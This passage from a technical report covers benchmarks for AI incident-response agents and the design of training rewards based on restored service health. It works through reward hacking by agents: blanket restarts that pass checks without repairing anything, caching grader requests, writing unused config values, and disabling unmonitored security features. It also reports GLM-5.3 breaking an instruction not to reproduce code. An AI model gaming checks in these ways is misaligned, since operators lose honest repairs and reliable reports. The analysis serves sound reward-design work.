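SRE-Marathon removes each fault after a planned lifetime of four to twelve minutes, so many repairs that passed on SREGym would have come too late there. On SREGym without noise, the average time to repair was 376 seconds for Codex and 771 seconds for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. The Stratus average exceeds SRE-Marathon's 720-second maximum, but both averages include timed-out runs, so successful repairs were usually quicker.

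When about six faults are active at once, an agent has to sort out the alerts before it can repair anything. As the load grew, most agents wrote more reports without making more repairs. In runs with Kimi K2.5, ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per call, while its requests for information rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

#### Evidence from lighter runs

Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules, where the testbed introduced five or ten faults and left them all in place until the end of the run.

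| Schedule | Runs | Alerts grouped | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, no cleanup | 6 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults, no cleanup | 6 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults, removed after 4–12 minutes | 3 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

The same agent with the same model repaired half of the faults in short runs but almost none in SRE-Marathon. The schedule could therefore explain most of SRE-Marathon's low repair rate, at least for this agent. Tian and colleagues call this a qualitative contrast because the short runs also used different machines, fault sequences and intervals between calls.

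The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because more time helps only if the agent uses it to find a better remedy. ReAct left 15 of 30 faults unrepaired even in the easiest setting. With ten faults, its most common outcome, at 56% of faults, was to act on the right service without fixing it. In the long runs, too, 44 of its 46 actions went to faults it never repaired.

Overlap and time could be separated with a simple experiment. The average number of active faults is roughly

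arrivals per minute × minutes each fault lasts

so a tester could halve the arrivals and double the lifetimes. The agent would face about the same number of faults at once, but have twice as long to repair each of them. If the repair rate then rose to 20%, say, the short lifetimes would be the main problem. If it stayed near 2%, the overlap or the agent's choice of remedies would be a better explanation.

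### Scores since the papers

Newer models do much better on SREGym, at least on a subset of it. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched a version of Devin for incident response. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that the new version diagnosed and repaired every fault in SREGym-Lite, a curated set of 17. They also list the best published result for each of several other models, some from their own tests and some from SREGym's public leaderboard on 15 October.

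| Model | Agent | Diagnosed and repaired | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% | Leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% | Leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% | Leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% | Cognition |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% | Cognition |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% | Cognition |
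| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% | Cognition |
| GPT-6 Astra | CloudThinker | 100% | Leaderboard |

CloudThinker's perfect score matters because it comes from the leaderboard, not from Cognition's own tests. It also suggests that the model accounts for much of the result, since CloudThinker went from 76.5% with Claude Opus 5 to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and two different agents reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

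Cognition's announcement describes this as saturating SREGym, but the figures cover 17 faults, not the full 90. It's hard to say how the two sets compare, but the short set may well be harder, since Claude Code scored 45.1% on it with Sonnet 5 and 60.7% on the full set with the older Sonnet 4.6. The short set has also changed. Su and colleagues tested on a version from early September with 21 faults, which was no longer on the leaderboard by 6 October.

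Datadog, a monitoring company, released its own model, Scout 1.0, in the same month. According to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026), Scout examines production alerts before an engineer starts work, and Datadog trained it to be cheap enough to run often. Clark and colleagues note that Datadog also reported SREGym results for Scout. Because Scout is designed to investigate, those results are better evidence about diagnosis than about repair.

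Models still have plenty of room to improve on ITBench-AA, which grades only diagnosis. At its launch in May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first with 47%, while GPT-5.5 scored about 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%. Gemini averaged 83 turns per task and GPT-5.5 only 31, so its longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2%.

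The same model with Codex scored 76.5% on SREGym-Lite, where it also had to make a repair. Its score on ITBench-AA was probably lower because that benchmark grades more strictly, deducting points for every extra component an agent blames.

### How many problems are behind a score

A success rate from a few problems is a rough estimate. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for it is the Wilson formula:

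[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of independent problems and z is 1.96. For Stratus's nine out of 13, p is 0.692 and the interval runs from about 42% to 87%.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in AIOpsLab's first experiments | 6 of 11 | 28% to 79% |
| Stratus on AIOpsLab | 9 of 13 | 42% to 87% |
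| Devin Oncall on SREGym-Lite, counting each fault once | 17 of 17 | 82% to 100% |

Stratus may well be better than AIOpsLab's first agents, but these two scores alone don't establish that. And an agent that fixes 85% of such faults on average could plausibly fix 17 out of 17.

The formula treats the problems as a random sample from a larger group of outages, but benchmark builders choose them by hand. The interval therefore leaves out the biggest uncertainty, which is how closely the problems resemble a particular company's outages.

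#### Repeated runs

Running each problem several times helps less than it seems to, because the runs aren't independent. In an extreme example, Su and colleagues built a diagnosis program around Jev, a model that chooses among supplied answers, and ran it five times on each of 21 faults. It passed 80 of the 105 runs (76.2%), but it passed the same 16 faults every time and failed the other five every time.

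The repeat runs added no information about new faults, so the result should be counted as 16 of 21 faults, which gives an interval of 55% to 89%. If all 105 runs were independent, the interval would be 67% to 83%.

Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. With m problems and k runs of each, the effective number of independent runs is

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the runs of one problem are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For Su and colleagues ρ is 1, which gives 105/5 = 21. If ρ were 0.5 for SREGym's 270 runs, they would be worth 135 independent ones, and Stratus's 78.5% would have a margin of about seven points either way. Claude Code's 75.6% is well inside that margin. Testers can get a sharper comparison by checking which problems one agent solves and the other doesn't, because both face the same set.

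The 13 problems with failures unique to SREGym are much too few for fine distinctions. Claude Code's diagnosis rate on them rose from 38.5% without noise to 51.3% with it, a difference of five runs out of 39. Noise is unlikely to help an agent find a fault, so the rise is probably due to chance.

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent with an 80% success rate always fixes the same 80% of faults or fixes any given fault four times out of five. The first kind of agent is easier to use because engineers can learn which outages to handle themselves.

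#### Different fault schedules

SRE-Marathon's faults come from a random schedule, and a different schedule can change the result a lot. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 scored 20.1 on Astronomy Shop under the schedule that all methods shared, and 7.3 and 17.0 under two others, one of them on a larger cluster. It repaired 5.1% of the faults in the run where it scored 7.3, so 2.4% isn't a firm upper limit on these agents' repair rate.

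Every method faces the same fault schedule, which makes the comparison fairer. But the ranking might not hold on another schedule, and Tian and colleagues report only one run per method on each application. A 20-point gap between two methods is probably real, but one of three points could easily disappear.

### Public problems and the best of several tries

SREGym's code, like AIOpsLab's, is public and includes the correct diagnoses, so a model may have been trained on them, and an agent with web access could look them up. There is no direct evidence that this explains the recent perfect scores, and the models involved are also much stronger in general, so we would expect higher scores anyway. But a high score on public problems is weaker evidence of ability than the same score on hidden ones.

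Tian and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for SRE-Marathon, because its three applications are public. They wrote new code faults and require the agent to name the exact artifact responsible, which makes a remembered answer less useful. ITBench withholds most of its scenarios, which is stronger protection as long as they stay secret.

Developers can also fit an agent to a public set without memorisation. Rachleff and colleagues describe regularly testing models on debugging benchmarks and choosing the most effective. This is sensible engineering, but luck tends to inflate the best of several scores. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of handling each fault. It handles all 17 with probability 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If a company tries three equally good versions and publishes the best result, the chance that it publishes a perfect score rises to about 42%.

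Testing the agent on faults written after it was finished would address both issues. SREGym's design makes such faults fairly easy to produce, because its 90 problems use only 2.5% of the workable pairings of fault and component.

### Results on real incidents

Real incidents avoid some of these weaknesses because nobody designed them as test problems. But most of the published figures on real incidents come from companies that sell the agents, and those figures mostly measure diagnosis.

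ResolveAI, one of these companies, tested its model SRE-1 on 49 difficult production cases, with five runs of each. The company reports in Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* that a single investigation found the cause 38.8% of the time. It also tested its complete product on 178 production alerts and says the product solved about twice as many as general coding agents did. Because the 49 cases were chosen to be difficult, 38.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary alerts. It does suggest that an agent can score perfectly on 17 testbed faults and still miss the cause of many real ones, although SRE-1 is a small model and the strongest models may do better.

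Datadog grades its agent on incidents that its own teams have labelled, using archived telemetry and a language model as judge. This measures diagnosis only. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* is a larger test of diagnosis on simulated failures, with 1,079 tasks, including some where nothing is wrong. With that many tasks, the sampling error on an overall score is about three points. The repair benchmarks in this report are all much smaller.

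Rachleff and colleagues give some evidence of repair in production, reporting that Devin Oncall handled 50% of incidents from start to finish at AngelList, an investment platform. They don't say how many incidents there were, how serious they were, or how many came back. An agent could reach 50% much more easily at a company with many minor, repetitive incidents than at one whose incidents are rare and unusual.

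They also report that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause, where there is far more telemetry to search and the software is older and more unusual. One common mistake is to take correlation for causation. If an outage starts ten minutes after a software release, an agent may blame the release and roll it back, although the real cause is a database that was filling up all week. The rollback can even seem to confirm the diagnosis if it restarts the service and relieves the database for a while. Cognition uses a second agent that reviews the first one's reasoning and treats a recent release as a lead to follow up.

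Google's *AI in SRE* points out that a wrong action in production can immediately cause widespread disruption, whereas a mistake in a development sandbox stays there. None of the headline repair rates account for this damage. An agent that fixes nine outages and makes the tenth far worse still scores 90%. Clark and colleagues themselves say that a high SREGym score is necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production.

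Some companies are holding back for this reason. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Junghun Kim, an engineer at the game publisher Krafton, told a conference in June 2026 that AI can still misjudge an incident and take an action that is hard to reverse. Krafton uses AI to help its engineers but leaves the response to them. Its average repair time has fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and Kim credits the company's response process rather than the AI. A vendor could have presented the same figures as a success for its agent. To separate the agent's effect from that of the response process, a company would have to compare similar incidents with and without the agent over the same period.

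## Using restored health as a training reward

False passes matter more when the mitigation check supplies the training reward, because training can turn an action that passed by accident in a few episodes into the agent's usual response to an outage.

### How a rare false pass becomes a habit

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, use to train a diagnosis model. The model produces several responses to the same situation, and each response i earns a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

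Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and k of n attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). In a group of eight attempts, this advantage is 1 when four pass and 2.65 when only one does. A lone false pass on a hard problem is therefore reinforced more strongly than a real repair on a problem the agent solves half the time.

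In this constructed example, an agent can respond to an outage in two ways. It can restart everything, which takes three minutes and passes in 40% of episodes without repairing anything. This pass rate is close to the share of ITBench problems that Stratus passed by restarting pods. Alternatively, the agent can diagnose the fault, which takes 15 minutes and leads to a real repair in 25% of episodes. At first it restarts everything only 5% of the time. After each round, the trainers adjust the agent so that how often it uses each approach matches that approach's share of the passes.

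| Rounds of training | Episodes with a blanket restart | Pass rate | Faults really repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% | 24% |
| 5 | 36% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 85% | 38% | 4% |

The pass rate rises throughout, so anyone who watched only that number would think the training was working.

The example leaves out that the agent might get better at diagnosis, but better diagnosis alone doesn't remove the incentive to restart first. If an agent that can repair 60% of faults restarts everything first and diagnoses only when that fails, its pass rate rises to 76%, while its real repairs fall to 36%.

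A time penalty can strengthen the incentive to restart a service instead of diagnosing the fault. If the reward falls by 0.02 for each minute, a restart earns 0.34 on average, while a diagnosis that succeeds 60% of the time earns only 0.30. Speed matters in an outage, but a trainer should be careful about rewarding it until the check can distinguish a restart from a repair.

### Building a reward step by step

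A better reward for outage repair could combine five measurements:

- **H, restored health.** H is 1 if the grader's own test requests succeed throughout a period of normal traffic, and 0 otherwise.
- **F, fault gone.** F is 1 if the fault is no longer there. For the wrong port, the grader checks that the original network name sends traffic to the port where the program listens.
- **C, collateral damage.** This is the share of services outside the fault's reach that are worse off than in a run where nobody acts.
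- **V, violations.** This is the number of forbidden actions the agent attempts.
- **Q, diagnosis.** Q is 1 if the agent names the right cause, and 0 otherwise.

One way to combine them is

R = H × F × (0.8 + 0.2Q) − 2C − V

Because the formula multiplies H and F, the agent earns nothing for a healthy service that still contains the fault, or for a corrected setting in a service that still doesn't work. A correct diagnosis adds a little, but only to a successful repair. The weights are a matter of judgment. With these weights, damage to half of the unaffected services cancels out a perfect repair, and so does one forbidden action.

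The table applies the formula to three responses to the wrong-port fault, in a case where 20 services are outside the fault's reach.

| Response | H | F | Q | C | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the port and names it as the cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Corrects the port, but blames another service and slows down two of the 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Names the port, but routes traffic around it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

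A reward for restored health alone would give all three responses a 1.

A score of zero for routing around the port is harsh, since users can post again. A trainer who wants agents to mitigate first could give a reward of 0.2 for restoring health without a repair. In the earlier example, a blanket restart would then earn 0.08 on average, and diagnosis would earn at least 0.20. An agent that restarted the service and then repaired the fault, as a good engineer often would, would still get full credit.

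The deductions can also discourage the agent from trying. An agent that does nothing scores 0. If every attempt causes damage of C = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 each time, and without a correct diagnosis it has to repair more than 25% of faults to average more than 0. Early in training, it may learn to do nothing. Starting with small deductions and raising them as the agent improves would help.

#### What an agent could still exploit

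Each term of the formula leaves some room for gaming.

An agent may be able to recognise the grader's test requests and make only those work, for example by storing their answers. The requests should therefore vary between episodes and look like ordinary traffic.

The fault check needs to accept several correct repairs, and each one it accepts gives the agent another result it can try to imitate. If the check reads only configuration, an agent could write the expected values without making the program use them. H detects this only if the test requests depend on the setting.

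C covers only the damage that the grader measures, so an agent could still switch off a security feature or delete old records without penalty if the grader doesn't check for those actions. If the baseline included only the services that were healthy when the agent first acted, the agent could also reduce the deduction by waiting for the outage to spread.

V works only for actions that someone thought to forbid. It should count every attempt at a forbidden action. SRE-Marathon penalizes only once, which is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a poor rule for training.

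Some evidence suggests that an instruction without a penalty isn't enough. When the security company Irregular tested how well the model GLM-5.3 could find software vulnerabilities, it told the model not to reproduce code from memory. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking.

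Q usually depends on a language model's judgment, so training can teach an agent to write reports that the model scores highly. Keeping Q inside the brackets limits the harm, because a persuasive report earns no reward without a repair.

### Slow episodes, rare successes and unreliable checks

OpenSRE, an open-source project that is building a training environment for incident response, describes failures in distributed systems as slower, noisier and harder to simulate than coding tasks. An episode might take roughly five minutes to set up, 12 minutes for the agent to work (about Claude Code's average on SREGym) and three minutes to check, so one cluster could run 72 episodes a day. One training pass with eight attempts at each of 3,623 faults needs 28,984 episodes, which would take about 400 days on one cluster or four days on 100, and training usually needs more than one pass.

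Expensive processors shouldn't sit idle during those 20 minutes. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) describes an agent trained with GRPO on tasks in a real cloud provider's web console. One service runs the agent's attempts and a separate set of machines updates the model, so the trainers can add capacity for attempts without buying more for updates.

A testbed like SRE-Marathon, with about 60 faults in a nominal 90-minute run, could grade 40 faults an hour on one cluster, compared with three in the estimate above. But the best method in SRE-Marathon repaired only 2.4% of the faults, so a trainer would see about one real repair an hour. At Claude Code's success rate on SREGym, three episodes an hour would produce more than two repairs.

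#### When nearly every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If all eight attempts fail, each has the average reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of p and independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both passes and fails is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When training compares the rewards from several attempts at the same outage, the agent learns only from groups that include both a success and a failure. If each attempt independently restores health with probability p, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both when p is 50%, but only a 15% chance when p is 2%. At 2%, the trainers would waste about 85% of the cluster time.

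Starting with easier problems helps. In the short version of SRE-Marathon, with five faults and no cleanup, the ReAct agent repaired half of the faults, which is close to ideal for this kind of training. Another option is to reward a correct diagnosis even when the repair fails. This gives the agent something to learn from, but it also lets the agent keep collecting rewards for reports without ever repairing anything. A trainer could use this credit early and withdraw it once repairs become more common.

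#### When the check is wrong

Flaky checks do less harm in training than one might expect, as long as they are equally flaky for every approach. Let a be the chance that an approach really repairs the fault, α the chance that the check accepts a bad repair, and β the chance that it rejects a good one. The expected reward is

a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α = α + a(1 − α − β)

If the error rates α and β are the same for all approaches and add up to less than 1, the approach with the highest true fix rate a still earns the most reward on average. Under these conditions, random errors slow training but don't make it favor worse approaches.

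The restart example goes wrong because the false-pass rate α is 40% for restarts and close to zero for everything else. Uneven false failures also distort training. If a check runs too early, it rejects slow repairs such as code patches more often than quick ones such as rollbacks, and training will favour rollbacks even where a patch is the right fix. So it is worth measuring the check's errors separately for each type of repair before training.

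*AliyunConsoleAgent* uses two kinds of reward. If a task has a definite outcome, a program checks for it in the cloud provider's audit logs. For other tasks, two judges must agree, or the trainers discard the episode. A trainer could do the same for outages by running the recovery check twice with different requests and discarding episodes where the results differ. The discarded episodes may well be the difficult ones, though, such as those where a service recovers only part of the time. Audit logs are also weaker evidence for repairs than for console tasks, since they can show that somebody changed a port but not that users can post again.

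#### When episodes start from different states

If the testbed isn't reset properly between attempts, training can reinforce the wrong behavior, because GRPO assumes that all attempts in a group faced the same problem. If leftover damage makes a good repair fail, training will make that repair less likely. An attempt that gets a milder version of the outage earns undeserved credit. Rebuilding the whole application for each attempt is safest, and the estimate of 20 minutes per episode already includes the rebuild.

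Recorded incidents avoid the problem, but only for diagnosis. For future work, *Cloud-OpsBench* proposes training on agents' investigations of these incidents, with credit for the facts they establish along the way.

### Where the training episodes could come from

Clark and colleagues call a training ground for agents "a clear next step" for SREGym. Its 47 basic faults yield 3,623 workable pairs of fault and target, and the 90 benchmark problems use 2.5% of those pairs.

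| Kind of fault | Faults | Possible targets | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Kubernetes faults | 25 | 139 pods | 3,475 |
| Faults specific to MongoDB, a database | 4 | 18 pods | 72 |
| Storage faults | 5 | 6 pods | 30 |
| Faults in the programs that manage applications | 6 | 5 applications | 30 |
| Hardware and operating-system faults | 3 | 3 machines | 9 |
| Other | 4 | 1 to 3 targets each | 7 |

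General Kubernetes faults make up 96% of the pairs. A wrong-port fault that can target 139 pods gives 139 episodes, but an agent has probably learned most of what it can from them after the first few. If a trainer picked pairs at random, only about one episode in 400 would involve hardware or the operating system, where the tested agents did especially badly. Choosing the type of fault first and the target second would give these faults a fair share of the episodes.

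Before a pair is a finished episode, it also needs a recovery check that works for it, and somebody has to confirm that the fault causes a failure. For the general faults, one check could probably serve many targets by comparing the deployment with its original settings and then testing the service.

#### Holding out whole fault types and applications

A random split of the pairs would make a weak test. The training set might contain a wrong port on user-service, and the test set a wrong port on the neighboring text service, so an agent could pass by always checking the port first. A trainer should hold out whole types of fault and at least one whole application. For example, the agent could train on 37 of the 47 faults in four of SREGym's five supported applications. The other ten faults in those applications would test whether it can handle new kinds of fault, and familiar faults in the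 fifth application would test whether it can navigate a new system. The hardest test would use the ten held-out faults in the fifth application.

Training on all 3,623 pairs would include the faults behind the 90 benchmark problems, so SREGym could no longer measure that agent fairly.

Testing on held-out faults doesn't catch every bad habit. An agent that has learned to restart everything will try the same thing on a fault it has never seen, and a lenient check will pass it again. The final test therefore needs a stricter check than the one used in training, and many faults that survive a restart.

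### What companies and researchers have trained

Most published training so far rewards diagnosis. ResolveAI's SRE-1, announced in November 2026, is a 27-billion-parameter model that finds the root causes of production alerts. According to the company's announcement, carried by Business News This Week, reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% (from 17 to 95 successes in 245 attempts, five on each of 49 difficult cases). The final training run took 7.4 days on up to 512 graphics processors, or at most about 91,000 processor-hours.

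These are the company's own figures, and they don't concern repairs. During training, ResolveAI froze every tool at the moment the alert fired so that the model couldn't find the answer in later data. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means the model couldn't have seen the effects of a repair. The announcement doesn't explain how the company calculated the reward.

The company's research group, Resolve AI Labs, describes the reward as an open research problem. Engineers disagree about root causes, and companies sometimes revise their incident reports months later. The group is developing separate models to judge open-ended investigations. Root causes are easier to establish in testbeds, because whoever injects a fault knows what it is.

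Datadog used that advantage to train Scout 1.0, which, like SRE-1, learned to investigate. Sugue reports that the company started with an existing model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated investigations. Datadog built the simulations from past incidents and telemetry from real alerts, with known causes and no customer data. Scout practised with tools modelled on those in Datadog's investigation product. It also outperformed the original model in SREGym, which suggests that some of the skill carries over to systems outside Datadog.

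Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AIOpsLab problems, but their reward doesn't use AIOpsLab's recovery check either. The model proposes the next step of an investigation, and a language model scores the proposal. Reasoning quality and choice of target each count for 30% of the score, and most of the rest depends on an accurate summary of the evidence, valid formatting and the right type of action. Training this way takes fewer resources because the proposed steps don't have to be run on a live cluster. But the model learns to propose steps that the scoring model rates highly, whether or not they would end an outage.

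One test on AIOpsLab is better than most because it holds out types of fault. After training on 23 tasks, the model's success rate on 63 tasks with unseen fault types rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, a gain of about six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%, one task fewer than the trained model. AIOpsLab has only two applications, so the model had probably seen the test applications in training.

*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a way for agents to learn from recorded investigations instead of live episodes. It describes two versions of the reward, both for diagnosis. One is all or nothing and depends on whether a language model accepts the agent's root cause. The other gives credit at each turn, using a model of what distinguishes better investigations from worse ones.

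At least one published study has trained a model on repair. In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Ansible playbooks, which are scripts for automated system administration. The model receives a report naming the broken service and the type of failure, so it has little left to diagnose. It first learns from expert examples, then practises on simulated failures, and finally learns from the results of real repair attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that the model beats nine general-purpose models, by up to 49.32% on average, on the MicroRemed benchmark, which runs each playbook on a live system.

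MicroRemed has only seven types of failure, including overloaded processors, lost packets and failed pods. Clark and colleagues object that all of its faults come from Chaos Mesh, but Zhang and colleagues also describe configuration faults that they inject directly. For training, the check of whether a repair worked would be a bigger concern than the range of faults. If the injector overloads one service's processor, the check measures only that service's processor use. Zhang and colleagues say this ensures 100% accuracy. The check may well be accurate about processor use, but a playbook that shut the service down would also lower it. So might a playbook that moved the load to a neighbouring service and overloaded that instead. A model trained with this check as its reward would have no reason to avoid either.
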